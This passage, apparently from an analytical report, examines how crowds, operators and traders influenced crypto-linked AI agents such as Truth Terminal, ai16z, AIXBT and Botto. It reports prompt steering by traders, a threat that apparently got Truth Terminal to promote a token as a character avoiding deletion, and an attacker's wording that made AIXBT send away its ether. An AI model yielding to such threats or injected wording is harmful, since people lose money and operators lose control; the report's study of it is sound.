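| 1:28 am | Truth Terminal endorses the coin | 12 |

The bot came up with the name, but someone else, still unidentified, created the coin. The bot had also vowed to keep writing about Goatseus Maximus until it came into existence, and earlier that day it had posted about a proposed collection of Goatse-themed digital collectibles. People had been pitching coins to the bot for months, and Lazar describes swarms of bots on X that look for popular memes and promote coins based on them. One such coin had recently been made in honour of another AI account, Fi, which then had an exchange with Truth Terminal. With so many people and bots looking for new memes, an hour was enough time for somebody to turn this one into a coin.

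Ayrey denies that he or the bot created GOAT. Lazar notes that Ayrey had signalled in August that he intended to do something like it, which is a reason to take the suspicion seriously. The known holdings are evidence against it. Blockworks put Ayrey and the bot's combined share at about 0.3% of the supply, all of it received as gifts, and someone who had secretly launched the coin could easily have taken far more at the start. But that figure covers only the wallets known to be theirs.

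The crowd asked the bot to endorse GOAT, and then Ayrey did. Squiffs writes that traders who had bought the coin coaxed the bot into discussing it, and the endorsement came twelve minutes after Ayrey's question. That question casts doubt on his claim that he did not inject messages into the bot's prompts. He may have meant that he never told it what to answer, but his question still put the coin in the bot's prompt.

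### What "all of the branches" can tell us

Ayrey told Walker that he asked the bot several times whether it endorsed or condemned the coin and looked at all its possible answers. "Basically in all of the branches it was like 'yep, I endorse this,'" he said, so he approved the post. If that is right, he did not have to search for a rare answer, which counts in his favour.

How strong a point depends on the number of branches. A model that endorses the coin with probability p will do so in all of n independent branches with probability pⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the lowest p that is still reasonably consistent with a unanimous result:

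p = 0.05^(1/n)

For five branches p is 0.55, for ten 0.74, and for twenty 0.86. So if Ayrey looked at five, the model might have endorsed the coin only a little more than half the time, but if he looked at twenty, it very probably would have endorsed it most of the time.

However, the branches all continue the same text, which that night was full of messages from traders, so their agreement does not show that the idea was the model's own. Ayrey made a similar comment when users complained about the bot's posts. "100% of all of its probability branches right now are coin shilling," he wrote. (Shilling means promoting something for profit.) He added that he would have to rethink how mentions worked, so he thought the messages people sent to the bot were causing the promotion.

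Ayrey could replay that night's saved context without the traders' messages to see how much of the bot's enthusiasm came from them. He could also leave the messages in and ask about an unrelated coin. If 90 branches endorse that coin too, the bot was agreeing with whatever people put to it, but if only ten do, GOAT's resemblance to the bot's training data mattered.

There is some evidence that the bot mattered. Hundreds of opportunists had pitched tokens to the account before October, and GOAT was the one that took off with its help. But Ayrey was choosing which posts the bot answered, so its apparent restraint may have reflected his choices.

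The model was most likely responding to traders who wanted publicity and an operator who asked the decisive question, on a subject its training had inclined it to discuss. This explanation does not require the model to have planned anything.

### Did the endorsement move the price?

GOAT started on Pump.fun, a website where anyone can create a coin, with a total value of about $4,000. It was worth $19 million by the time Squiffs reported on the endorsement. Ettinger also writes that the value jumped when the bot posted about it. These reports make it very likely that Truth Terminal helped raise the value, although traders were already trading the coin two hours before the endorsement. The blockchain records every trade, so anyone can measure how much of the rise happened before 1:28 am.

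Nearly all memecoins fail, and Blockworks suggests that buyers could justify choosing this one because AI agents had supposedly spent months creating it. If so, this also suggests that people bought it because of the whole story of Truth Terminal, including the billionaire, the strange religion and, most recently, the endorsement.

Most of Truth Terminal's followers arrived after GOAT launched, so they weren't simply obeying an agent they already knew. The coin seems to have increased the account's popularity more than the account's earlier popularity helped the coin. The account had 8,500 followers after the grant in July, 63,400 about a week after the coin's launch, 113,000 when the coin was worth $450 million, and about 250,000 by March 2025.

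Buyers seemed to care whether the bot wrote its own posts. On 20 October it wrote "grouops" instead of "groups". Dozens of users concluded that a person must be typing, and holders sold. According to The Defiant, the coin's price fell by nearly 60% to $0.21, which wiped more than $150 million off its value. It then recovered to $0.39.

The typo was very poor evidence of whether a person or the model wrote the post, since both make such mistakes. Ayrey explained that the model's spelling gets worse the longer it reads X, because it starts to imitate what it sees. Even without that effect, if the bot posted 30 times a day and misspelled a word in one post out of 500, it would have made seven or eight such mistakes in the 125 days since its first post.

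The sale is better evidence of what the traders believed. At least some thought that human authorship would make the coin less valuable, or expected other traders to think so. If Ayrey had been writing the posts himself and calling them the bot's, he would have been hiding something that mattered a great deal to buyers. His method of choosing branches is a milder version of the same problem. He had disclosed it, but the reaction to one typo suggests that many buyers had not heard or had not taken it in.

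The next day, according to the LessWrong reconstruction, the bot briefly endorsed a coin called $Russell, whose value rose by 30% within hours. The endorsement may have caused the rise, but memecoins often move that much without one. As with AIxbt's picks, one success is weak evidence of influence without a count of the failures.

### Gifts that worked as advertising

People soon began sending the bot coins it had not asked for. Walker says investors often give public figures large amounts of a memecoin in the hope that they will promote it. Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding* calls the practice "cheap advertising". The coins cost almost nothing to create, and a single post can make the sender's remaining coins worth much more.

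Fans searched the old Backrooms conversations for ideas and found an outline of a coin called SCOOP, which somebody then created. Fartcoin, which took its name from Truth Terminal's posts, reached a total value of $2.4 billion in January 2025. According to Pirate Wires, these were two successes among thousands of coins people made in the bot's honour.

The bot could not spend any of this. MDZ reports that Ayrey created its wallet for Solana, the blockchain on which GOAT trades, and did not give the bot access. Lazar adds that trying to trick the bot into sending money was futile because it could act only through Ayrey. In October 2024, however, Ayrey said he would let the model see the wallet's balance. That would make it easier for gifts to influence its posts, because each gift would change the text it reads.

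Ayrey disclosed that he held 1.25 million GOAT himself, worth about $490,000 on the day The Defiant reported it and more than $800,000 a few days later. He said he hadn't traded any of it and wouldn't sell until he had published a plan, a research paper and an artist's statement. Even if he never sold, holding the coin gave him an incentive to let the bot praise it. Disclosing the holding makes covert steering less likely, but he did so after the endorsement, when early buyers had already bought.

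Published figures for the bot's wealth differ. Know Your Meme dates the bot's first million dollars to 18 October, based on a Reddit post, while Lazar gives 20 October, when the bot's 1.93 million GOAT reached $0.52 each. The dates may differ because Know Your Meme counts the whole wallet and Lazar counts only GOAT. Walker's article gives two figures for the bot's peak holdings in 2025, about $50 million in one passage and $66 million in another.

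Neither peak can have come mainly from the GOAT the bot held in October 2024. There are about a billion GOAT, so when they were worth $1.3 billion in total, the bot's 1.93 million were worth about $2.5 million. Unless it later received far more GOAT, the rest was in other coins. The totals are also based on market prices at the time, and little-known coins that people had sent in the hope of a mention often could not all have been sold at those prices.

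### The hack

On 29 October 2024, while Ayrey was on holiday in Thailand, hackers took over his personal X account and used it to promote their own memecoin. He told Walker that they had used fake documents to impersonate him to the company that managed his web domain. He got the account back after three days. The crypto wallets and Truth Terminal's own account were safe.

Some people suspected that Ayrey had staged the hack to sell a coin without taking the blame. But a respected blockchain investigator supported his version of events and linked the attack to a larger hacking operation.

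The hackers chose Ayrey's account because people who followed the coins were watching it closely, and they did not need a language model to exploit that attention. This makes it hard to measure Truth Terminal's influence from its posts alone. According to Walker, Ayrey was also praising GOAT online, and traders searched both accounts' posts for clues. A price rise after both had posted could have been caused by either.

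### A post made after a threat

According to Pirate Wires, Truth Terminal once posted about a token because an account had threatened to throw the bot into a bathtub with a microwave.

If the story is accurate, a follower was steering the agent. The follower threatened it and demanded something specific before it posted, and the post benefited whoever held the token. The model could not be physically harmed, but it was playing a character that did not want Ayrey to delete it, and such a character might well give in to a threat. Pirate Wires does not name the token, quote the post or say when this happened, so it is hard to check independently whether the threat came shortly before the post or whether the token's price moved afterwards.

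The claim that the bot mentioned the token because of the threat also needs support. Traders were constantly asking the bot to mention their coins, so it might have mentioned this one without the threat. Ayrey could replay the exchange with the threat, with a polite request, and with neither, generating 100 drafts each time. If the token appears in 70 drafts with the threat, 65 with the polite request and 5 with neither, asking was enough and the threat added almost nothing. If it appears in only 10 with the polite request, the threat worked.

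Ayrey says that the account could not post without him, so either he approved a post that someone extracted with a threat, or he was supervising less closely than he suggests. The first is quite possible, since he tries to publish what the model seems to intend and might have found the exchange funny. In that case, the user got the post past both the model and Ayrey's review.

Ayrey eventually built a filter to reduce the bot's contact with crypto talk because he had concluded that the crowd had too much influence over it. Comparing the bot's posts before and after the filter could help show why it posted about coins. A sharp drop in those posts would mean that messages about coins had been causing many of them, while an unchanged rate would mean that the cause lay in the bot's memory or training. The comparison would require knowing when the filter was added and checking that Ayrey did not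 also start discarding more drafts about coins.

### The Truth Collective

In early 2025 Ayrey set up the Truth Collective, a foundation intended to hold the bot's wallets, intellectual property and other digital assets until AIs can legally own property. Pirate Wires reports that the foundation lets the bot enter contracts with the help of human custodians. Ayrey wrote that he ultimately wants the bot to "own itself".

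The arrangement could limit how Ayrey uses the money, if the custodians are independent and the rules bind him. It does not change who approves the posts, and Ayrey was still approving them when Walker's article appeared in October 2025.

He also has an interest in the bot's future choices. He runs Upward Spiral Research, a laboratory backed by two venture capital firms and an independent investor. According to Pirate Wires, the bot has repeatedly offered to give him all its memecoin money, and he hopes that it will one day choose to become an investor and sit on his board. If that happens, he will both browse the branches and receive the investment. The custodians would need to see every branch, and preferably have somebody else ask the bot whether it wants to invest.

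GOAT had fallen to about $80 million by October 2025, roughly 94% below its peak of $1.3 billion. MDZ's article, which was online by June 2026, lists the account as having 250,000 followers, the same number as in March 2025. It says people still create memecoins and send them to the bot in the hope of a mention.

### Who was walking whom?

Ayrey compares Truth Terminal to a badly behaved dog that is "walking me in a sense", especially once people began to give it money and egg it on. He told CIP that its humour had persuaded him to act on its behalf. This is partly plausible, since he built it a wallet, hired a team and created a foundation, and probably wouldn't have done so for an unfunny bot. But he had also decided at the outset to ask the model what it wanted and try to carry that out. Doing so brought him money, publicity and investors, which were reason enough to continue even if the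 model had no special power of persuasion.

Fabian Stelzer, a cognitive scientist who founded the AI platform Glif, told Walker that the audience was choosing to suspend its disbelief and enjoyed pretending that the bot was more real than it was. In his view, the bot has no desires and is "kind of dead" between prompts. This fits the fans who went along with the jokes better than it fits the sale after the typo, because people who know they are pretending have no reason to panic at a hint that a human is involved. However, traders who know the bot is an act will still sell if they expect others to leave.

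Kevin Munger, a political scientist at the European University Institute, is more worried about owners. He doesn't accuse Ayrey of anything illegal, but he thinks the project points to how people will soon use such tools "to convince people to send their owners money". Whether or not Ayrey planned it, the gifts ended up in wallets he controlled. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* adds that Ayrey could change the bot's code or shut it down whenever he liked.

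The LessWrong reconstruction concludes, by contrast, that an AI manipulated a market in pursuit of its goals. That conclusion fits poorly with its own timeline, in which a trader supplied the coin and the operator asked for the endorsement. A sceptic whom Ettinger quotes understates the AI's role by saying that it was merely "coached" and that unrelated people did the rest. The coin took its name, Goatseus Maximus, from one of the AI's posts and could hardly have existed in that form without it.

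Ayrey's favourite explanation is hyperstition, a word for stories that help to make themselves true. Truth Terminal announced that it would write about Goatseus Maximus until it existed, and an hour later a stranger created it as a coin, GOAT. People then began to say that an AI was about to become a millionaire. The story attracted buyers, who raised the price, and the higher price made the bot a millionaire. Anyone who held GOAT profited from repeating its story. Ayrey said at the time that a coin gives people "an extra incentive to spread a meme far and wide", as Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* reports.

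This describes the feedback between the bot and its crowd well, whether or not the model wanted anything. It also explains why a misspelt word could do so much damage: doubts about the story lowered the price, and a lower price made the story less convincing. But it doesn't fully explain why GOAT succeeded, because people told similar stories about thousands of other coins connected with the same bot, and almost none came true.

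## Agents steered by token holders

People who bought GOAT got no formal say in what Truth Terminal posted. Like anyone else, they could write to it and hope that Ayrey published an answer. Two weeks after GOAT appeared, a fund called ai16z offered buyers of its own token more influence. An AI would run the fund, take investment tips from token holders, and learn whose tips to trust. If this had worked as described, a crowd would have steered an agent by rules set in advance.

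Shaw Walters, a developer then known online as Shaw, launched the fund on 24 October 2024. Its AI, Marc AIndreessen (AI Marc), imitated the investor who had given Truth Terminal $50,000. The fund's name, ai16z, was a play on a16z, the abbreviation for that investor's firm. AI Marc ran on Eliza, the same framework as the invented Marrow.

### What the token was said to buy

Walters raised the money on Daos.fun, a website where people collect money from investors and trade on their behalf for a fixed period. According to The Block's *Marc Andreessen shoutouts help AI-powered VC fund ai16z to nearly $100 million* (2024), holders could exchange their tokens for a share of the fund's assets if it succeeded, or sell them to someone else. The fund was due to expire after a year.

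Three days after the launch, the fund held about $1 million in assets, but its tokens had briefly been worth a total of $96.6 million. Someone who bought at that price got a claim on about one cent of assets for each dollar. Buyers paid the other 99 cents because they hoped the AI would trade well, liked the joke, or thought somebody else might soon pay more.

The token was also supposed to buy influence. ElizaOS's *Introducing ai16z* (2024), a launch statement signed by "Marc AIndreessen", called the arrangement a "marketplace of trust". ai16z's *X Space Notes* (2024) and a later project page, ElizaOS's *Marc AIndreeson*, fill in the details:

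1. A holder with enough tokens gets access to a chat channel with AI Marc. There they recommend a coin and state how confident they are.
2. The program makes a simulated trade on the tip, using real market prices but no money.
3. It later checks what the trade would have earned. A good tip raises the holder's trust score, which runs from 0 to 100, and a bad one lowers it. Being wrong about a tip given with high confidence costs much more than being wrong about a hunch.
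4. When AI Marc decides what to buy, it gives more weight to people with high scores and to people with more tokens.

The launch statement presented token weighting as a protection against manipulation. It does stop people from gaining influence through fake accounts, because $1,000 of tokens carries the same weight in one account as it does spread over a hundred. But somebody with $1 million of tokens has a thousand times as much weight as somebody with $1,000.

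### Two holders with different tips

The project's notes call trust and holdings "two balancing factors" without giving a formula. The launch statement says each member's weight will be proportional to their stake, and the simplest way to do that is to multiply:

influence = trust score × tokens held

In an invented example, Ines has 1,000 tokens and an excellent score of 90, while Omar has 50,000 tokens and a poor score of 30. Ines's influence is 90,000 and Omar's is 1,500,000, which is 94% of the total. If they recommend different coins and the fund divides $10,000 between the coins in proportion to influence, it puts $9,434 into Omar's coin and $566 into Ines's. If her coin then gains 20% and his loses 10%, the fund loses about 8%. An even split would have gained 5%.

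Ines can't fix this by being right more often, because even a perfect score would give her only 6% of the influence. Omar's score would have to drop below 1.8 before she had more influence than he did.

A formula that adds the two factors would give her more influence. She has 75% of the pair's trust points and 2% of their tokens, so if each factor counts for half, she gets 38.5% of the influence. She would outweigh Omar only if trust points counted for about two-thirds of the result or more. Whether the system rewarded good judgement or wealth therefore depended on the formula, which the project's notes didn't specify.

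Holdings were very unequal. In its recap of the first week, ElizaOS (2024) reported about 6,800 new holders and one investor who had owned 16% of the tokens. If the 6,800 had shared the rest equally, he would have had about 1,300 times as many tokens as each of them. Under the multiplying formula, one of these holders with a perfect score would have outweighed the investor only if the investor's score was below 0.08 out of 100. He donated most of his tokens, 11% of the supply, to fund development and rewards for creators, and kept about 5%. The donated tokens went into a wallet that needs several people's signatures. If those tokens counted towards influence, the people who controlled the wallet had more than twice his remaining influence.

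The scores could be misleading. If 1,000 people each recommend five coins at random, and each coin has an even chance of rising, about 31 people will be right all five times. A dishonest holder could do better than chance by recommending a rarely traded coin and then buying some, since even a small purchase can push up its price. The simulated trade would show a profit even if nobody could have sold at that price. The holder could then use their high score to persuade the fund to buy coins they wanted to get rid of. ElizaOS lists gaming and collusion among the possible problems, and suggests audits and automatic detection of odd patterns. The project also planned to keep wallet information off the public leaderboard of scores.

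So even a working marketplace of trust could have let a few holders steer the agent at the expense of the others.

### Who was running the fund?

Within days of the launch, Protos' *Marc Andreessen’s crypto-trading AI breakthrough is human-operated* reported that people, not AIs, were running all the funds on Daos.fun. It pointed out that ai16z's creator and owner was a human called Shaw, although the fund described itself as "fully managed by Marc AIndreessen". (The article also says the fund's assets peaked at around $96 million, but by The Block's figures that was the value of its tokens.)

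Protos did not trace any particular trade to a person, but the project's own notes largely support Protos's conclusion. According to ai16z, the agents were running on test servers and developers' computers on 27 October. The team planned to test the technology first, then make practice trades on paper, and only then trade real assets. It wanted AI Marc to eventually run on the kind of sealed hardware that TEE_HEE used, with no developer in control.

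These notes showed that the AI was not yet trading, but buyers who read only the fund's description would have thought it was, and some evidently did. One enthusiast quoted by Protos called it the "First AI agent running a fund by itself".

Trust scores played no part in the rules the project later described for selling coins. If less than $500,000 of a coin had changed hands in the past 24 hours, the project was to sell at most $500 at a time, at least five hours apart. If more had, it was to sell an amount worth 20–40% of each incoming purchase, so a $100 purchase would prompt a sale of $20 to $40. These are sensible ways to sell without crashing the price, but an ordinary program can follow them without a language model or advice from holders. According to ElizaOS, 70% of the profits went into buying ai16z tokens.

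Some of the fund's purchases also benefited Degen Spartan AI (degenai), a second agent by its founder, Walters. Most of the fund's early assets were degenai tokens, and the notes say that it would use its 1% management fee to buy more. This was public, but it meant that the fee would go into degenai whatever the holders recommended.

The biggest early push to the price came from outside the project, when Andreessen shared a screenshot of AI Marc's X profile with the words "GAUNTLET THROWN". The token's value rose to nearly $100 million. According to the project's recap, he had read a challenge in the profile's biography. The AI had not yet made any investments that could have attracted buyers.

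In those first weeks, token holders could advise the AI, but it did not control the money. Insiders ran the fund, and a famous investor influenced the crowd.

### Why public wallets can't settle it

In *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) looked across the whole field of investment agents for evidence that the AI had later taken over. They started with about 1,900 crypto projects labelled as AI and could classify 1,035 of them as trading or investment agents. They examined ten of these more closely, favouring the largest of each type, so the ten are not a representative sample.

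Of the ten, only three actively traded pooled money: ai16z, Axelrod, and Alpha Arena (a live competition between language models). Two more put money into passive schemes such as interest-earning accounts. The other five, including Truth Terminal and AIXBT, gave advice or simulated trades.

Four of the ten had public wallet addresses. Yu and colleagues could see what each wallet had done but could not establish whether a program or a person had made the decisions. Outsiders can't tell from a project's use of Eliza either. The framework's code is public, but trading is an optional extra, and they cannot see which extras an agent has switched on.

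The researchers also interviewed the teams behind Eliza and Virtuals Protocol, a rival platform. The Eliza team said that language models "cannot trade well" without human insight. The Virtuals team said that few agents on its platform could do anything advanced. Both teams had reasons to make their technology sound impressive, so these admissions are good evidence that most of the agents they knew about were not skilled traders working alone. The interviews do not show who signed any given transaction.

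A dated ai16z log of each tip, the tipster's score, the AI's decision and the trade would be far more informative. If the fund bought 40% of the coins that high scorers recommended and 5% of those that low scorers did, accuracy was affecting its trades, whereas buying 20% of both would mean the scores had no effect. The log could also show whether the AI followed large holders' tips more often than those of small holders with the same score.

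### The peak, the lawsuit and the settlement

The token kept rising until January 2025. Yu and colleagues date the peak to 9 January, when the tokens were worth $2.7 billion in total. A later lawsuit put it on 2 January, at just over $2.6 billion. The fund had also grown by then, but its own peak of $23 million was less than 1% of the tokens' peak value. Later that month the project changed its name to ElizaOS, after Andreessen's firm demanded that it stop using a name so similar to the firm's. By March the token had lost 92% of its peak value.

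On 20 April 2026 Gorka Pikabea, a resident of Spain, filed a proposed class action in a federal court in New York on behalf of everyone who had bought the token. The defendants included Walters and his company, Eliza Labs. According to The Block's *Eliza Labs founder declares native token 'dead,' winds down foundation* (2026), the central claim was that the defendants had marketed a fund as run by an independent AI while Walters and other insiders controlled it.

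ClaimDepot's *They Named It After a Top VC Firm* describes two further allegations. According to the complaint, Walters said publicly in November 2024 that the project would not create a new coin, although he had already been working on one for at least two weeks. When he released it, an older coin with almost the same name fell by about 87%. The complaint also alleges that a wallet linked to one of the fund's managing partners sold its holdings just before Walters made his announcement. If a court had found this to be true, it would have been a clear example of insiders profiting at the expense of a crowd that lacked their information.

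The other allegation concerns the autumn of 2025, when the project replaced the old token with a new one and raised the supply from 1.1 billion to 11 billion. Holders needed ten new tokens for each old one to keep their share, but the complaint says they received only six, or 60% of the new supply in total. Someone with 1% of the old tokens would have had 0.6% of the new ones. If the system weighted advice by holdings, that person would also have lost 40% of their influence over the agent. Insiders and private investors would have gained both the share and the influence that existing holders lost.

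The developers rejected the suit. ElizaOS reported that one of them, who goes by Odilitime, said it was without merit and that the team had code to prove it had built everything it committed to. That may be true without answering the main complaint, because code showing that somebody wrote a trust engine doesn't show that the engine, rather than a person with the keys, decided what the fund bought.

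In late April, ElizaOS's *Fact Briefing* (2026) reported the shutdown of Eliza Labs, along with assurances that a separate foundation still had money and was responsible for the token. A new steering group was to organise marketing and governance. Walters accused someone else of market manipulation that had hurt the token's valuation, but the briefing gives no evidence for this.

The two sides then settled, and the case ended with dismissals in July 2026 without a court ruling on the claims. On 4 August Walters announced that the token was "dead" and the foundation was winding down. He wrote that the foundation had handed over "the rest of the treasury and all the ..." to the holders whom the law firm represented (Castro, 2026, *ElizaOS Founder Declares Token "Dead" Due to Lawsuit Settlement*). He called the claim ridiculous and said the project couldn't afford to fight it. Hours before the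 announcement, he had told followers that his team was raising capital for the Eliza software.

The settlement is weak evidence about who was right, because a project that is almost out of money has good reason to settle whether or not the claims are true. If it would settle 90% of the time when the claims were true and 80% when they were false, the settlement would multiply the odds that they were true by only 1.125.

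Walters said the team decided to give up the treasury, and he does not mention asking the token holders, which suggests they had little control over it. The Defiant's *Eliza Labs' Shaw Walters Says ai16z Token Is 'Dead'* put the token's total value at about $305,000, down from a peak of $2.5 billion, and reported that Walters said he owned none of it. He kept the rights to Eliza and said he would never again connect a token to it.

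The evidence that insiders controlled ai16z is therefore good for its first weeks and reasonable for its last ones. For the time in between, nobody outside the project can say how often a person overrode the AI, or whether the AI was making decisions at all. The claim that insiders covertly steered the holders is also unproven. The fund's description of itself supports that claim, but the project's openness about its unfinished technology is evidence against it.

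### Virtuals and its 17,000 agents

ai16z was one fund with one token. Virtuals Protocol, which opened in October 2024 on a blockchain run by the crypto exchange Coinbase, lets anyone create an agent and a token to go with it. Cryptonewz (2025) counted more than 15,000 agents with tokens by January 2025, and Yu and colleagues counted over 17,000 by September.

An agent's token first goes on sale along a bonding curve, a formula that raises the price as more people buy. Suppose the price starts at one cent and rises by a cent for every 1,000 tokens sold. After 50,000 sales a token costs 51 cents, and the first buyers have made about fifty times their money on paper. They can collect that gain only if others keep buying, so they have a reason to promote the agent. The platform also benefits from popular agents, because buyers must pay in its own currency, VIRTUAL, which creates demand for it.

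These incentives encourage promotion, but they don't give holders any control. Yu and colleagues write that on the platform, a planning program breaks an agent's goal into tasks and assigns them to specialised "workers", while the developer decides which tools the agent has. They describe no way for a holder to give the agent orders. The Virtuals team also told the researchers that agents did better when their founders identified themselves publicly. Buyers apparently cared who was behind an agent, perhaps because they suspected that person was in charge.

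### Luna and the follower target

Luna is one of the agents on Virtuals. The follower target that its developers gave it makes cultivation part of its job.

Some of Luna's posts appear in a field study of crypto agents on X by Chaffer and colleagues. In December 2024 they published an article about "incentivized symbiosis", a phrase for aligning the interests of people and AI agents. Seventeen days later, they searched X for the phrase and found several agents discussing the idea in a single thread. Luna wrote that transparency would "align with my goals for the future of AI", then asked another agent whether AI without a central authority sounded like a recipe for chaos.

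Chaffer and colleagues, two of whom are affiliated with Gemach DAO, interpret such exchanges as a sign that agents are beginning to take part in culture. The thread is less impressive when read closely. An account that didn't identify itself as an AI started it by inviting agents to contribute ideas. Two of the agents that joined in made nearly the same remark about the "potential benefits and challenges" of the concept, and both asked to hear more. If the phrase came from the researchers' article, as its oddness suggests, an idea had spread from people to agents. The thread shows no sign that the agents passed it on to any people other than the researchers, who were searching for it.

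Luna may have asked the other agent a question to get replies, or just because chatbots tend to end posts that way. Luna's developers could find out by replaying old conversations with and without the follower target.

Luna's developers set its aim. There is no good evidence that token holders steered it, and the field study did not measure whether Luna changed its followers' behavior.

### AIXBT's market tips

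AIXBT had a much better chance of getting people to act. It posts about which crypto tokens look promising. According to Cryptonewz, by January 2025 it had 400,000 followers on X and its own token was worth $650 million. Its followers buy crypto and can act on a tip in a few seconds.

Nobody seems to have published a study of whether AIXBT's tips moved prices, and the average gain that BeInCrypto reported has no comparison group. The times of trades would at least show how often AIXBT was reporting on rallies already under way.

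Its operator could run a better test by letting the program choose 40 coins to recommend and publishing a random 20 of them. If the published coins gained 12% in the next hour and the others gained 2%, the posts added about ten percentage points. Followers would face less risk than usual, since they would see only half as many tips.

AIXBT's token gave holders no meaningful share in a fund. On 30 November 2025, Yu and colleagues found 421,080 wallets holding the token and $3,393 in assets under the agent's management, less than a cent per wallet. The token's price depended on how much interest people took in AIXBT, so large holders would have wanted the agent to attract attention, whether or not its tips were good. Nothing published shows that they could influence the agent beyond replying to its posts like other users.

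Marino and Juels describe an attacker who got AIXBT to send away its ether without needing to hold any of the agent's tokens. With the right wording, this outsider had more power over the agent than a holder with thousands of dollars at stake.

AIXBT may well have steered its followers, which is more plausible for it than for any other agent here. Its instructions and discarded drafts are not public, so it is unknown whether its operator was steering it.

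### Who made money

If insiders were steering these crowds for profit, a small group would probably have gained and most holders would have lost. Yu and colleagues tested part of this by calculating the profit or loss of 925,323 wallets that had held the tokens of 11 agent projects on the Solana blockchain, including ai16z and Truth Terminal (through GOAT). They left out agents on Virtuals, so the results don't cover Luna or AIXBT.

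They compared each wallet's balance from one day to the next, counting an increase as a purchase at that day's price and a decrease as a sale. They assumed that people sell their oldest tokens first. Suppose someone buys 100 tokens at $1 and another 100 at $2, then sells 150 at $1.50. They make $50 on the first 100 and lose $25 on the next 50, for a profit of $25. If the price then drops to 10 cents, their remaining 50 tokens, which cost $100, are worth $5. That is a paper loss of $95, which brings the total to a loss of $70.

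By the end of February 2026, the wallets had lost a combined $191.7 million. A selection of the projects shows how uneven the losses were. The combined results are the average result per wallet multiplied by the number of wallets.

| Project | Wallets | Average result | Median result | Wallets in profit | Combined result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ai16z | 323,320 | −$14 | −$3.93 | 26.1% | −$4.5 million |
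| Truth Terminal (GOAT) | 287,946 | +$84 | −$0.01 | 35.8% | +$24 million |
| Zerebro | 222,433 | +$38 | −$0.19 | 23.7% | +$8 million |
| Big PharmAI | 27,104 | −$874 | −$1.85 | 26.7% | −$24 million |
| Aiccelerate DAO | 9,982 | −$16,614 | −$29.69 | 6.2% | −$166 million |

About $166 million of the net loss comes from Aiccelerate DAO, which had only 1% of the wallets. Holders in the other ten projects together lost about $26 million. The total is therefore a poor guide to what happened to ai16z's holders, who as a group nearly broke even. Even so, about 215,000 ai16z wallets, two-thirds of the total, lost money, compared with the at least 3,945 identified in the lawsuit.

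A net figure also doesn't show how much money moved between holders. The winners gained about $2.2 billion in total, so the losers must have lost about $2.4 billion. The top 1% of profitable wallets made $1.81 billion, or 81.4% of the winners' gains, averaging about $700,000 each. These 2,590 wallets were 1% of the 259,016 winners and 0.3% of all wallets, although they are described in the study's summary as the top 1% of wallets. Of all wallets, 62.2% lost money, and the typical loss was small.

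Yu and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with early insiders and large investors taking most of the value. Luck could also explain it, and a wallet address doesn't show whether its owner is a founder or an ordinary buyer. Someone who bought ai16z in its first week because they liked the joke and sold in January would be among the biggest winners without any special knowledge.

The method may even hide some insiders, because it treats any tokens that arrive in a wallet as a purchase, including gifts. If a project gives a team member a million tokens when the price is $1, and they sell them all at 60 cents, they make $600,000, but the study would record a loss of $400,000. This could change the total considerably. One Aiccelerate wallet shows a loss of $56.7 million, about a fifth of what all the project's tokens were worth at their peak. That would be a very unusual loss for an ordinary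 buyer, so the wallet may belong to an exchange that holds tokens for many customers, or to someone who got them free.

The study is also inconsistent about the peak of the holders' combined paper gains, giving it as $3.85 billion in one place and $2.4 billion in others. It covers only one boom and bust. Solana's own currency fell 54% from its peak during the study period, so some of the agents' average fall of 93% was due to the wider market.

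Yu and Sui work at Pantera Capital, which invests in crypto, and Zhao works at Ava Labs, which develops blockchain technology. The researchers compare how money moved between holders to Ponzi schemes but stress that they aren't accusing anyone. They attribute the results to an immature market rather than a flawed idea, an explanation their employers would presumably prefer. But the figures reflect badly on the industry, and they come from public ledgers, using queries that the researchers published.

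To show that insiders had steered the holders, an investigator would need to link wallets to team members and compare those wallets' trades with announcement dates. The complaint against ai16z tried to do this for one wallet, but the case settled before a court tested the claim.

The study's clearest result for a prospective holder is that an agent's success did not reliably benefit the people who owned its token. ai16z's treasury made a substantial profit on the coins it held, while its token holders as a group lost slightly. The reverse happened with Truth Terminal. In theory, ai16z holders had a claim on the fund's assets, but they had to sue to get the best-documented payout from the treasury to any of them.

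## Agents with fixed rules for votes and payments

ai16z's notes gave no formula for weighing its holders' advice, so outsiders could not work out whose advice counted. Two other crowd-directed agents had published rules. Botto, a program that has made and sold pictures since 2021, counts votes to decide which picture to sell. Freysa, a chatbot that held a prize fund in November 2024, charged a fee for every message. With rules like these, an investigator doesn't have to guess from timing whether the crowd affected the agent. It is harder to find influence that goes around the rules, or through steps that nobody outside can inspect.

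### From 70,000 pictures to one

The German artist Mario Klingemann designed Botto. Holders of its token, BOTTO, govern it through a DAO called BottoDAO. According to Botto's documentation and Botto's *Voting Points (VP)*, each weekly round works like this:

1. An algorithm combines random words and phrases into prompts, favouring features of prompts whose pictures did well in earlier votes. Image models turn the prompts into as many as 70,000 pictures.
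2. A "taste model", trained to imitate the community's voting, selects 350 of them. They join about 700 survivors from earlier weeks in a pool of 1,050.
3. Voters see two pictures at a time and choose one. In the last 24 hours they can also boost their favourites on a leaderboard.
4. The picture with the most voting points becomes that week's work and goes to auction as an NFT, a token that represents one particular item. The 349 pictures with the fewest points leave the pool.
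5. The votes become training data for the prompts and the taste model.

Rounds are grouped into 13-week periods, each usually with a theme. In the thirteenth week, the taste model selects the work without a vote.

*This artist has made millions of dollars. And it's not even human* (Chung and Holland, 2026) gives the figure as 70,000 pictures a day. That would be over 25 million a year, which doesn't fit its own figure of about 7 million unseen pictures since 2021, so the weekly figure is more likely to be right. The program that selects which drafts voters see used to reject a smaller share of them. When *Botto* (Klingemann, Hudson and Epstein, 2022) described the system, it made 4,000 pictures a week and voters saw about one in 11. Now they see at most one in 200 when it runs at full capacity.

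### What the voters get

Botto's *Auction* describes how sale money is currently divided. If a picture sells for 1 ether (about $2,000 in March 2026), the marketplace SuperRare keeps 0.15. Of the remaining 0.85, voters get 40% (0.34 ether), the treasury gets 50% (0.425), and a trial reward scheme gets 10% (0.085). Botto's rewards page, which is older, divides the voters' share according to the points each person spent that week. Someone who spent 1% of the points would get 0.0034 ether, or about $7, whichever picture they chose. They would also need to have staked a minimum number of tokens, meaning locked them up with the project. The minimum is 2,000 according to the rewards page and 100 according to Chung and Holland.

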